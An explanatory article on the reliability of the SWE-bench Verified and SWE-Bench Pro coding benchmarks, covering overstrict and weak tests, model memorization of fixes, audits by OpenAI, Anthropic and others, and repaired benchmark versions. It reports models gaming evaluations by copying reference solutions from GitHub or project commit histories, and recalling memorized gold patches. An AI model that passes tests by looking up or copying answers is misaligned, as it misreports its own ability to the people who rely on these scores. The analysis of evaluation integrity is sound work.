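The balance between undeserved passes and undeserved failures also changes as models improve. A model that always wrote correct code would gain nothing from weak tests but would still fail some overspecified ones, so its score could only be too low. A poor model loses little to overspecified tests because most of its patches are wrong anyway, but weak tests can pass some of those wrong patches. Yu and colleagues' results fit the part of this pattern that concerns weak tests. With the same simple scaffold, the stronger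 tests rejected 28% of GPT-4o's passing patches and 22% of Claude Opus 4.5's. If this continues, the benchmark will understate the progress from one model to the next, because the older model's score will include more undeserved passes and the newer model's score more undeserved failures.

None of these studies produced a corrected score, because each looked for only one kind of error. Yu and colleagues graded only patches that had already passed, so their checks could only lower scores. Yao and colleagues did the same and assumed that the official tests never require more than the issue does. They acknowledge that a benchmark can break this assumption and fail a correct patch, but they did not address that problem. Aggarwal and Hu graded only patches that had failed, so their checks could only raise scores.

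### Stricter tests can create the flaw OpenAI described

A patch must pass every test to earn credit. Adding tests, the obvious remedy for weak ones, therefore can't expand the set of accepted patches, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*. A correct patch that an existing test rejects will still fail, and the new tests may reject other correct patches.

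Yu and colleagues built two safeguards against this danger into SWE-ABS. An AI model looked for new tests that depended on details of the gold patch, such as an exact error message, and rewrote them. The method also loosened new tests that rejected invented patches that behaved just like the gold patch.

Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found that, despite the safeguards, 53 had new tests that were still tied to the gold patch. In one of them, pytest-7205, pytest crashed under a strict Python setting when it displayed a value made of raw bytes. The gold patch converts the value to readable text and happens to shorten it to 42 characters, though the function it uses for this normally allows 240. One of the new tests required the text to be no longer than 42 characters, so a fix that used the normal limit would have stopped the crash but failed the test. This test is narrow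 in OpenAI's sense, even though it came from a project designed to improve the benchmark.

Yu and colleagues revised or removed the faulty tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. Leaving out all 53 affected tasks gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2% of the passing patches, so most of the rejections don't depend on those repairs. Both counts could still be wrong if Yu and colleagues missed any faulty tests when checking by hand, and OpenAI's 2024 reviewers missed many in the same benchmark.

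They describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, meaning that their tests reject 10.6% of correct patches. Wu and colleagues note that the figure is actually the share of tasks with a faulty new test. A faulty test might reject nearly every correct patch for its task or almost none, so the share of correct patches rejected could be much higher or lower. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring both how many wrong patches a stronger set of tests rejects and how many correct ones it accepts.

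*SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies both measures to tests written by AI models, using 619 tasks and large pools of patches. To succeed on a task, a set of tests must detect the original bug, reject every wrong patch in the pool and accept every correct one. This standard is harsh because one misjudged patch fails the task. According to Wu and colleagues, the most successful setup detected the bug and accepted the gold patch in 59% of tasks, but met all the requirements in only 9%. The benchmark also relies on the official tests to label each patch as correct or wrong, so if an official test is overspecified and rejects a correct fix, a new test that accepts that fix counts as a failure.

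## How did later models pass tests called nearly impossible?

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Seven months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0% on the benchmark, so on average it must have passed at least 62 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had found flawed.

Models remembered some of the details these tests require. They may have worked out others from the issue and the code, and some of the flaws were probably milder than OpenAI thought. The published evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

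### A parameter from a later version of Django

OpenAI gives the example of django-14725, which concerns formsets, groups of forms that Django puts on one page so that people can edit several database records at once. A user wanted to let people edit existing records but not add new ones. The hidden tests turn this on with a parameter called `edit_only`, so any fix that uses another name fails.

GPT-5.2 writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. While working on this task, it wrote that an `edit_only` parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that the code it was given might be older. It then decided to add the parameter, noting that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django did introduce `edit_only` in version 4.1.

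A programmer could guess the name `edit_only` from the issue, which complains that Django has no way to create an "edit only" view. Another might just as sensibly choose `can_add`, to match Django's existing `can_delete`. Watkins told Latent Space that a test like this "would be pretty impossible to pass without this contamination knowledge", which overstates the difficulty of this task. Still, GPT-5.2 evidently didn't guess the name, since it also identified roughly which version the parameter came from.

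GPT-5.2 remembered Django's public history, which it could have learned without seeing the benchmark. A working Django developer might know the same thing. This makes the problem hard to fix. Benchmark builders often add a canary string, a unique marker that lets AI companies filter the benchmark out of their training data, but Glaese pointed out that ordinary project code on GitHub has no such marker. A company could delete every copy of SWE-bench from its data and still train on Django's release notes, documentation and fixed code.

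OpenAI hasn't said whether the 31 tasks are among the 82, or whether GPT-5.2 solved them once or repeatedly. If all 31 are among the 82, GPT-5.2 passed 38% of the flawed tasks. Either way, 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score gained in the six months before the audit.

### GPT-5 questions three models

To gauge the extent of the problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal something specific about the task. It could change its instructions and questions, write the opening words of the other model's reply, and adapt its approach to earlier answers.

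After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new information about the task had appeared and rated the contamination from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked the strong cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strong examples they published.

One of these is django-11451, in which Django's login code queried the database even when nobody had supplied a username. GPT-5 proposed a "memory game" and gave GPT-5.2 the task's ID and part of its title. GPT-5.2 named the right file, class and method, and produced these lines:

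```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

OpenAI describes this as the exact gold patch, though GPT-5.2 had labelled it approximate. The lines are the same, but GPT-5.2 put them in the wrong place. Some websites have people log in with something other than a username, such as an email address, and Django's code has a step that fetches the username from that other field. The gold patch puts the new check after this step, while GPT-5.2 put it before. On such a website, GPT-5.2's version would turn away people with valid logins.

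Gemini 3 Flash did better on django-11099, a bug that let usernames end with a line break. It gave the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change from the task's ID alone. But the issue already suggests ending the pattern with `\Z`, which is nearly the whole fix, so a model could pass without having memorized it.

These transcripts prove that the models had seen the fixes or text about them, but not that the models' scores are too high. A model that recalls a patch might have solved the task anyway, or might recall the patch too poorly to pass. Recall raises a score only where the model would otherwise have failed. This is most likely to happen with overspecified tests, because a capable model can write a correct fix without help but may need to remember the one name or message that the test accepts.

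OpenAI says it found evidence that models are more likely to succeed on problems they saw in training, because they know what the underspecified tests require. It didn't publish the comparison between seen and unseen problems, or report how many of the 500 tasks each model showed strong contamination on. Watkins spoke of "many instances", which could mean 20 tasks or 200.

The probe could also have missed some memorization. OpenAI deliberately left out reasoning models, although they get the highest scores. A model that can't reproduce a patch on request may still produce a memorized name when given the surrounding code, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`.

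*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) tested for memory in another way, by giving models only the text of an issue and asking which file contained the bug. The best model answered correctly up to 76% of the time. This can't all be memory, since a user who reports a bug in Django's `SelectDateWidget` has practically named the file. The paper concludes only that memory may explain part of the improvement in scores, and this test can't support a stronger conclusion.

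### What the later scores imply

A model that could pass none of the 82 flawed tasks could solve at most 418 of the 500 tasks, or 83.6%. No model had exceeded that score when OpenAI published its audit. Several soon did, according to Anthropic's system cards, its reports on the abilities and risks of its new models.

Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, then 95.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 96.0% in July. Each score is an average over five trials. Subtracting 418 from the number of tasks a model solved gives the smallest number of flawed tasks it could have passed.

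| Model | Score | Tasks solved | Flawed tasks passed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 404 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 443 | 25 (30%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 469.5 | 51.5 (63%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 475 | 57 (70%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 477.5 | 59.5 (73%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 480 | 62 (76%) |

The last column assumes that the model solved all 418 other tasks. If Opus 5 solved only 410 of them, it must have passed 70 of the 82. Opus 5 failed about 100 times across its five trials. If all 82 tasks were impossible, it would have failed at least 410 times.

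Mistakes by OpenAI's engineers would not change this result much. If only 74 of the 82 tasks were flawed, Opus 5 still passed at least 54 of them. The models also cannot have passed only the tasks with wide tests. OpenAI found 26 tasks with wide tests and seven with other problems. Even if Opus 5 passed all 33, it must also have passed at least 29 of the 49 tasks with narrow tests.

By a similar calculation, Opus 5 must have solved at least 97 (83%) of the 117 tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged, compared with an average of 31% for the systems in their study.

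The table may gain few new scores. Anthropic had already left SWE-bench Verified out of the summary of results for Opus 5, giving the 96.0% only in the detailed section. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, has scores for three other versions of SWE-bench but none for Verified, and gives no reason. *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), a late-November announcement from the coding company Cognition, compares eight models, including GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Opus 5.5, but SWE-bench Verified is not among its five benchmarks.

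### Where is the ceiling?

In February, Latent Space wrote that SWE-bench's original authors thought people should call the benchmark saturated, or used up, at a score of 87% to 95%. It didn't explain how they chose that range. A score of 87% leaves 65 tasks unsolved and 95% leaves 25, so they evidently expected fewer impossible tasks than OpenAI's 82. Opus 5 has since scored above 95%.

Watkins told the interviewer it was hard to give an estimate. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been very hard without contamination, so Watkins thought it "quite possible" that models had already reached the highest score a completely uncontaminated model could get. The leading models were then scoring about 80%.

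The later scores don't contradict Watkins, who was talking about how far a model could get without remembering answers. Opus 5's score shows only that a model can reach 96% by some means. The limit without remembered answers could still be near 80% or well above 90%.

Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, replied to the audit on Hacker News in April 2026. Press agreed that the benchmark was saturated "at 93.9%" and congratulated Anthropic, but said that anyone with a lower score could still improve. Press added that all benchmarks eventually become saturated and that the SWE-bench team was already building new ones.

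Other commenters correctly pointed out that this didn't answer OpenAI's complaint that tests reject correct code and that models have memorized the fixes. Press's advice works only if a model that improves from 80% to 94% is getting better at programming, rather than mostly remembering more function names. One commenter reasonably said that a model scoring 90% is surely better than one scoring 40%, but that nobody can tell whether 93% is better than 90%.

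Another commenter noticed the conflict between the audit and Anthropic's score. The commenter multiplied the wrong fraction of the benchmark by 59.4%, but the correct calculation also shows a conflict, because 16.4% of the tasks were flawed and Mythos Preview failed only 6.1%. The commenter wondered whether OpenAI's audited set was unrepresentative, but that can't resolve the conflict, since the 82 flawed tasks are in the benchmark however OpenAI chose which tasks to audit.

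In June, Press (2026) addressed contamination, arguing that scores starting near 0% show that models don't memorize the answers. The best model did score below 2% in 2023, when the fixes had already been on GitHub for some time. This is good evidence that having the fixes in the training data was not enough for models of the time to solve the tasks, but it tells us little about models three years newer, which can retain more of their training data and can test a half-remembered patch until it works.

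### Memory, inference or milder flaws

When a test requires something that nobody could work out, the best explanation for a pass is that the model remembered it. In pylint-4551, a model might guess `get_annotation` from the existing `get_visibility`, but nothing in the issue or the old code leads to `infer_node`. A model that passes this task almost certainly knows the later version of Pylint.

Anthropic found a case that shows how memory can matter even when a model doesn't need it to fix the bug. Mythos Preview wrote and tested its own solution to a SWE-bench problem. It then seemed to recall the gold patch, and its final answer contained the gold patch's helper functions. If the hidden tests had called those functions by name, the original solution would have failed and the final one would have passed.

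Newer models could also have learned from the audit itself. OpenAI's post, published in February 2026, includes the names `get_annotation` and `edit_only` and lists the three issues behind sympy-18199's tests. Opus 5's training data runs to May of that year. Some agents may have looked up answers rather than remembered them, because a bug left a project's later history visible until SWE-bench's developers fixed it, as team members explained on Hacker News.

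Yao and colleagues measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 80.5% on SWE-bench Verified, 15.5 points below the score Anthropic reported for Opus 5. On DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks that its builders wrote from scratch to avoid contamination, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% and Opus 5 scored 68.8%. One possible reason for the reversal is that Opus 5 has memorized more of the older projects in SWE-bench Verified. But Yao and colleagues didn't use Anthropic's scaffold or settings, and the two benchmarks contain different kinds of work, so the comparison isn't strong evidence of this.

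Memory alone also doesn't explain the later passes. Claude Opus 4.5 could quote a code comment from astropy-13236's gold patch word for word, yet it failed about 95 of the 500 tasks. All three models in OpenAI's probe remembered some fixes at a time when the best score was about 81%. Something else must have changed by April, even if newer models had only become better at recalling details when they needed them.

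Newer models may be better at inferring what a project's developers would do. A model that reads more of the code will more often pick the usual name, error type and place to store a value. This should raise the pass rate, because a narrow test accepts whatever the original programmer chose, and that programmer usually followed the project's conventions.

When Anthropic's staff read Fable 5.1's failed attempts at DeepSWE tasks, they found that the model had sometimes followed the codebase's conventions, or checked inputs more carefully than the task required, and had failed hidden tests written for a single reference solution. The tasks were new, so the model couldn't rely on remembered solutions, and good judgement wasn't always enough to pass. Anthropic didn't say how often this happened.

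Models may have passed some of the wide tests by doing more than the task required. On FrontierCode, a benchmark that penalizes unnecessary changes, Opus 5's score fell at the highest effort settings because it did this. A short instruction to stay within the task fixed most of this. On SWE-bench Verified, the same habit could help. For example, a model that restored the missing zero in sympy-18199 and also made `nthroot_mod` work for composite moduli could pass without remembering anything.

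OpenAI probably also overstated some of the flaws, since a model can often pass an unfair test by luck. If a test accepts only one of two sensible return values, half of all correct fixes might pass it.

Luck of that sort can't explain all the passes. If every narrow test had two equally likely answers, a model that always fixed the bug would pass about 25 of the 49 on average. Opus 5 passed at least 29 and Fable 5 at least 24. Those minimums assume that both models passed every other task, flawed or sound. They probably failed some of those, which would mean they passed even more of the narrow tests. So either most of the narrow tests accept the answer a good programmer would usually choose, which would make them less unfair than OpenAI thought, or the models had learned some of the answers.

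The most likely explanation is that the models relied mostly on memory for arbitrary names, and more on inference or extra effort for return values and wide tests. Nobody can quantify how much each contributed without knowing which tasks the 82 are.

### Anthropic's filter for memorized patches

Anthropic looked for memorization in Mythos Preview's results and concluded that it didn't explain the model's improvement. A Claude-based auditor compared each patch with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorized it. Evidence included identical code that could have been written another way and matching distinctive comments. Anthropic told the auditor to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A simpler program also checked for long stretches of matching comments.

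Anthropic then removed every task that either method had flagged for any of the models it compared, and recalculated the scores. No cut-off for the auditor's probabilities is obviously correct, so Anthropic tried the whole range. At its reference setting of 0.7, it removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench versions, which would be 40 to 75 tasks in Verified. Mythos Preview's 13.1-point lead over Opus 4.6 on the full Verified set shrank by no more than 3.5 points. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every cut-off, except that results were erratic when fewer than about 30 tasks remained.

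As Anthropic loosened the filter and put suspicious tasks back, the older models' scores fell but Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. This suggests some memorization, and Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview may have memorized some of the harder tasks, which the older models had failed to solve.

The programmer kmdupr33 challenged the argument with a simulation, published in *anthropic-error*. A simulated Opus 4.6 solves about 80% of 500 tasks, and the code gives each task a random probability of memorization between 0.05 and 0.9. A simulated Mythos solves every task that Opus solved and about half of the rest. For each extra task, the code raises the probability of memorization by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.65, capped at 0.9. All of the simulated Mythos's improvement therefore comes from tasks that look more memorized than before.

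With these settings, a cut-off of 0.7 would leave about 360 tasks. The imaginary Opus would have solved about 306 of them (85%) and the imaginary Mythos about 322 (89%). So the imaginary Mythos would still lead by more than four points after filtering, even if it had solved every extra task from memory. A lead that survives the filter doesn't rule out memorization, because an auditor that gives memorized patches middling probabilities will let many of them through.

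The simulation doesn't show that this happened. Its hypothetical lead falls by more than half, from 10 points to about 4.5, while Anthropic's real lead fell by about a quarter at most. Memorization could still explain most of the real lead if the auditor was worse at spotting it than the simulation assumes. Anthropic didn't report how often its auditor caught patches known to be memorized, a figure that would settle the question.

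Anthropic's better evidence is that Mythos Preview also improved on internal benchmarks, which Anthropic says are not in any training data. These results make it hard to believe that the model was no better at programming than Opus 4.6, but they don't show how it passed the flawed tasks. Remembering the name `edit_only` would be enough to turn a fail into a pass on django-14725, and an auditor looking for copied code could easily miss this because the patch might share nothing else with the gold patch.

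For the models it released in June, Anthropic referred readers back to this analysis instead of publishing a new one. Anthropic doesn't mention memorization in its section on Opus 5's SWE-bench scores.

### How to separate memory from inference

Anthropic used a more direct method on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. It rewrote 100 questions or images so that the right answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a new question might ask for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that had memorized the original answers should do worse on the rewritten set. Mythos Preview and two competitors all scored slightly higher on it, so Anthropic concluded that memorization contributed little.

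Researchers could do the same with narrow tests by changing the clue and the expected answer together. In django-14725, they would replace "edit only" in the issue with "update only" and change the tests to require `update_only`. They would leave the bug and the rest of the code unchanged, cut off internet access, and run each model many times on both versions.

| Name the model uses in the altered task | Likely reason |
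|---|---|
| `update_only` | It took the name from the issue and didn't need to remember anything |
| `edit_only` | It remembered the real version of Django |
| Another name, such as `can_add` | It made its own choice, and the test unfairly rejects it |

If the code contains a clue to the name, the researchers would change the clue. For pylint-4551, they could rename `get_visibility` to `read_visibility` throughout the project and have the tests import `read_annotation`. The code has no clue to `infer_node`, so they would replace that name in the tests with an equally plausible one, such as `infer_types`. A model with no memory of Pylint should do equally badly with either name. A model that passes only with `infer_node` remembered the name.

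Suppose a model passed 40 of the 49 narrow tasks in their original form but only 15 after the changes. Memory would then account for about 25 of its passes. If it passed 38 after the changes, memory would account for only about 2.

The experiment also needs programmers who have never seen the fixes to attempt the original tasks. If most of their correct fixes passed, it would mean OpenAI's engineers had judged the tests too harshly. If very few passed and the models still passed the altered versions, the models would be better than people at predicting what an unseen test requires. OpenAI could run the experiment on the right 49 tasks, but anyone else would have to start with the few that OpenAI has named and the ones that Aggarwal and Hu found.

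## What did auditing and repairing the replacement benchmark show?

SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified, had the same kinds of flaws. In July 2026, less than five months after recommending it, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation.

Other researchers have since tried to repair the benchmark. They can make an unfair task fair by loosening its test or by telling the model what the test requires. But a looser test may accept bad code, and fuller instructions may give away the solution.

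### Longer tasks with fuller instructions

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), at the data company Scale AI, built *SWE-Bench Pro* to fix two weaknesses of SWE-bench Verified. Models had probably trained on Verified's projects, and many of its tasks were tiny. Deng and colleagues counted 161 of its 500 tasks that need a change of only one or two lines. They left very small changes out of their own benchmark, where the average reference solution changes 107 lines across four files.

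SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and OpenAI audited the 731 that are public. These come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to keep such code out of their training data for legal reasons. The researchers also bought private code from startups and kept the tasks made from it secret.

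The benchmark is also designed to prevent unfair tests. The model gets a description of the problem, a list of requirements based on the tests and, where needed, the names of the functions and classes the tests use. For example, if a test checks for an exact error message, the requirements should include that message.

GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% with only the problem description. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives. That is probably part of the reason, but the additions also explain what to build, so they would help a model even if every test were fair.

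OpenAI preferred SWE-Bench Pro mainly because it seemed less contaminated. When OpenAI probed models' memory of the tasks, it found fewer and milder cases of contamination than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete gold patch. OpenAI acknowledged the benchmark was "not perfect", but it didn't report reviewing its tests.

### The July audit

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then ran an automated filter over each task's instructions, tests and models' past attempts. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and OpenAI reviewed those 286 in two ways.

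In one review, AI agents with access to the project's code examined each task several times. They could run the tests, study failed attempts and check whether nearby code settled a detail missing from the instructions. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, as broken.

In the other review, five software engineers looked at each task. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two results.

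OpenAI sorted most of the flaws into four categories. Two were narrow tests, now called "overly strict tests", and wide tests, now called "underspecified prompts". The other two were weak tests, which it called "low-coverage tests", and misleading prompts, which point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The instructions called for one space, but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

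The Decoder also wrote that the engineers and the agents agreed in 74% of cases. That figure is how often their choices of category overlapped, so it doesn't mean that they disagreed about whether the other quarter of the tasks were broken. OpenAI reports that "not broken" wasn't the engineers' most common label for any flagged task.

Engineers and agents disagreed most over weak tests. Engineers most often chose low coverage as the problem in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), compared with about 30 (4.1%) for the agents. That difference of 39 tasks could explain most of the gap between the two totals.

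Without those tasks, the engineers' total falls to about 180 and the agents' to about 170. Most of the remaining tasks are ones that a model might fail unfairly. The engineers' 180 can't all have been impossible, because a model that failed all of them could score at most 75.4%, and the best model had already scored 80.3%. The best model must have passed at least 36 of them.

Some models had passed tasks by copying the answers. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro in mid-June because models were finding solutions in the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that one leading model had copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that the model passed only 237 of them after the researchers blocked GitHub.

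The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July. This time OpenAI didn't recommend a replacement. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically to test models.

### Is SWE-Bench Pro worse than SWE-bench Verified?

OpenAI's two audits don't answer this directly, because they chose tasks differently and counted different flaws.

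| | SWE-bench Verified, February | SWE-Bench Pro, July |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 public tasks |
| How OpenAI chose tasks to review | o3 didn't consistently solve them | An automated filter flagged them |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Engineers per task | At least six | Five |
| Main flaws counted | Narrow and wide tests | The same two, weak tests and misleading prompts |
| Tasks judged flawed | 82 | 200 by agents and a researcher, 249 by engineers |
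| Share of the whole set | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The 30% is a share of the whole public set, so it is more comparable to the 16.4% than to the 59.4%. The comparison is still rough, because the July filter screened every public task and the February audit did not cover every Verified task. Excluding tasks whose main problem was weak tests lowers Pro's figure to about 23% or 25%, still above 16.4%.

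Aggarwal and Hu provide a better comparison because they used the same two AI judges on every task in both sets. The judges flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks as overspecified. They gave the most severe score to 33% of the flagged tasks in Verified and 45% of those in Pro. The main weakness is that Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks they knew to be fair, so they couldn't measure how often the judges wrongly flagged fair ones.

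Pro therefore probably has more unfair tests than Verified, even though Scale AI added requirements to prevent them. The size of the tasks may be the reason. A change of 107 lines in four files involves many small choices, and whoever writes the requirements has to notice every one that a test depends on.

### Loosen the test or add to the instructions?

A small addition repaired moto-4846, an unfair task from SWE-Gym. The researchers who made the repair describe it in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*. Moto is a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test their code without using the real ones. A user reported that Moto raised no error when removing a permission that didn't exist, whereas Amazon's service raises a `ResourceNotFoundException`.

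A programmer could fix this by raising the same exception with a message such as "Permission not found". The hidden test would reject that fix because it requires a different message, which the issue doesn't give. The researchers added the required message to the instructions and left the test unchanged.

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The issue | The issue and the required error message |
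| What the test requires | The exception with the message "No policy is associated with the given resource." | The same |
| Attempts a small AI model passed | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

They could instead have removed the check on the message and kept the check on the exception, which would have been safe here because the wording matters little. In other tasks, the part of a test that looks too strict may also catch real mistakes. For instance, when Aggarwal and Hu loosened the test for pylint-4661, it began to accept both the correct folder and an unsuitable one.

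Adding to the instructions doesn't weaken the test, but it can give away part of the solution. In dvc-4005, a task from a tool that tracks data and experiments, the issue describes a problem with metrics and plots, but the hidden test directly calls an internal function, `DvcTree.open`. Fair instructions have to name that function, which also shows the model where to make the fix, and finding that place is normally a substantial part of the work.

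The small model's result on this task also rose from 0 to 7 out of 8. A large improvement shows that the model needed the added information, but not whether the addition merely made the task fair or also made it too easy.

Rescoring models also takes more work after a change to the instructions than after a change to the tests. Aggarwal and Hu changed only the tests, so they could regrade old patches without running any AI system again. When the instructions change, every model has to attempt the task again, because its old patch was written for the old instructions.

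### Why most SWE-Gym repairs failed

The SWE-Gym audit shows how hard it is to add a missing requirement without revealing too much. Its two AI auditors had to back each suspected flaw with an alternative fix that the tests rejected. Of these fixes, 98% passed every regression test, so they rarely broke anything else.

The auditors found unfair tests in 1,091 tasks, 55% of those they judged. They ruled out repairing 471 tasks by changing the instructions. In some of these, the test used a private function or an internal part of the project, and naming it in the instructions would have revealed how the original programmer had built the fix.

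The researchers attempted to repair 588 tasks and accepted 184 of the repairs, or 31%. An AI model wrote each addition without using file paths or private names. They accepted a repair only if every added requirement matched a disputed part of the test, two AI judges saw no leak, and the repaired task passed the whole audit again.

Of the 404 rejected repairs, 341 failed a check on the addition or a trial attempt at the task, and 32 failed the second audit. For the other 31, the model couldn't write a suitable addition. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* doesn't give the number rejected for leaks, so the low acceptance rate shows only that acceptable repairs were hard to write.

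The accepted repairs helped. On 154 repaired tasks, the small model passed an average of 2.1 more attempts out of eight than before. On 92 unchanged tasks that the researchers measured again, its average stayed the same.

To test the auditors' judgement, two of the researchers checked 45 of the disputed requirements without seeing the auditors' verdicts. Both agreed in only 33 cases that the issue and the code had left the detail open, so the auditors may have been too quick to call some tests unfair.

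One dispute concerned MONAI, a library for medical imaging. A user reported that a function added an unwanted dimension to certain arrays, and used an example with the number 2 to trace the problem to another function. The hidden test also tried the plain number 5, so a patch that handled only arrays failed. Given the same test result, one AI auditor judged that the test went beyond the issue, while the other judged that the user's example already covered plain numbers.

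Flawed tests can do more harm in training than in a benchmark, because a model learns from the attempts that pass. In another Moto task, the issue specified that one function should return its results in pages, but the tests required this of a second function too. During training, 30 of 40 attempts failed only the test for the second function. The only attempt that earned a reward had changed both functions, so training on such tasks can teach a model to do work nobody requested.

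The researchers trained the small model on 512 original tasks and, separately, on 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Training on the audited tasks led to scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on a cleaned-up version of SWE-Bench Pro. The evidence is modest, because they ran each kind of training only three times and the two sets of results overlapped on both benchmarks. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had repaired instructions, so most of any benefit probably came from removing bad tasks.

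Leaving out the tasks the model had never solved took less work but gave no clear gain over the original set. Unfair tests were common among those tasks, but they also affected 28% of the tasks the model sometimes solved.

### Two repaired versions of SWE-Bench Pro

Aggarwal and Hu say they began SWE-Bench Pro Verified by collecting 119 tasks from the original benchmark that people had publicly reported as faulty. They revised 102 of them. In 75 cases, the reason was a narrow test that required a detail the task didn't state, such as exact text, a data type or an order. The 119 tasks don't show how common the flaws are, because people may not have examined the rest.

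The same project blocked websites that host code and hid the test files. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports that 186 of one model's passes then became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. For that model, access to the answers had apparently raised the score much more than unfair tests had lowered it.

Scale AI, working with Reflection AI, reviewed all 731 tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2. It repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

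| Main problem | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away details of the tests or solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or the task's environment affects the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| **Total** | **391** | **89** |

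The 480 repaired or discarded tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but they didn't all have unfair tests. About half had problems with the grading software or environment. The flaws closest to OpenAI's four categories (unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests) account for 190 tasks, or 26% of the benchmark. This is close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent review, but OpenAI hasn't published a list that would show whether they are the same tasks.

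Scale AI's engineers followed the rule that a task's instructions must state every behaviour the tests checked but must not explain how the reference solution achieved it. They never changed a test to match the instructions, and they discarded the task when the fault lay in the test. In one discarded task, a cache (a temporary store for data) would pass the tests even if it never stored or found anything.

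A repaired task from Vuls, a security scanner, concerns the names of Mac applications. When an application's proper name was unreadable, the original instructions led models to report it as `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample`. Engineers added to the instructions that the scanner should remove the `.app` ending. None of the systems tested before the repair solved the task, and all five tested afterwards did.

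Some of Scale AI's earlier requirements revealed too much. A task from Tutanota, an encrypted email service, specified which block of code to change around a function called `aes256Decrypt`. The new version specifies only which errors the program should report. People can still disagree about what counts as a leak. Engineers rejected the complaints about 45 tasks, and 26 of those complaints alleged a leak.

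To check a repair, Scale AI gave the new instructions to a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution. It kept the repair only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. Passing is good evidence that the instructions contain enough information, but it can't rule out that they contain too much, since instructions that gave away the answer would also help the engineer pass.

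Many repairs were to something other than the tests or the instructions, such as the grading script. In a task from Flipt, software for switching program features on and off, a thorough fix also updated a sample settings file. The hidden tests came with their own changes to that file, and the grading script couldn't apply them over the model's edits, so correct patches failed before the tests could run. This caused 44 failed runs by two models. The new script restores the original file before applying the tests' changes.

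### Near-perfect scores after the repairs

Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, or 99.4%. Every task was solved by at least one of the 11 systems, and the lowest score was 87.2%.

The repairs don't explain the whole rise from the 80.3% that OpenAI reported in July. Scale AI had removed 89 tasks, and it tested newer models. To measure the effect of the repairs, researchers would have to run the same model on the old and new versions of the same tasks.

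Scale AI offers some evidence of this kind for 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every system it had tested before the repairs failed 18 of them. Afterwards, all the leading systems solved 15. Better programming is unlikely to explain such a large change, so the original instructions probably caused many of the earlier failures.

The repaired benchmark now has little room to distinguish the best models. Scale AI selected 51 harder tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even these tasks don't reliably separate the top four systems. Scale AI argues that the full set is still useful for comparing cheaper models and for catching faults in coding products.

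Repairing the tasks also can't remove what models have already learned. Scale AI blocked internet access to stop the models from looking up solutions, but the original fixes were public before any of the models came out, so some of the 99.4% could still come from memory.
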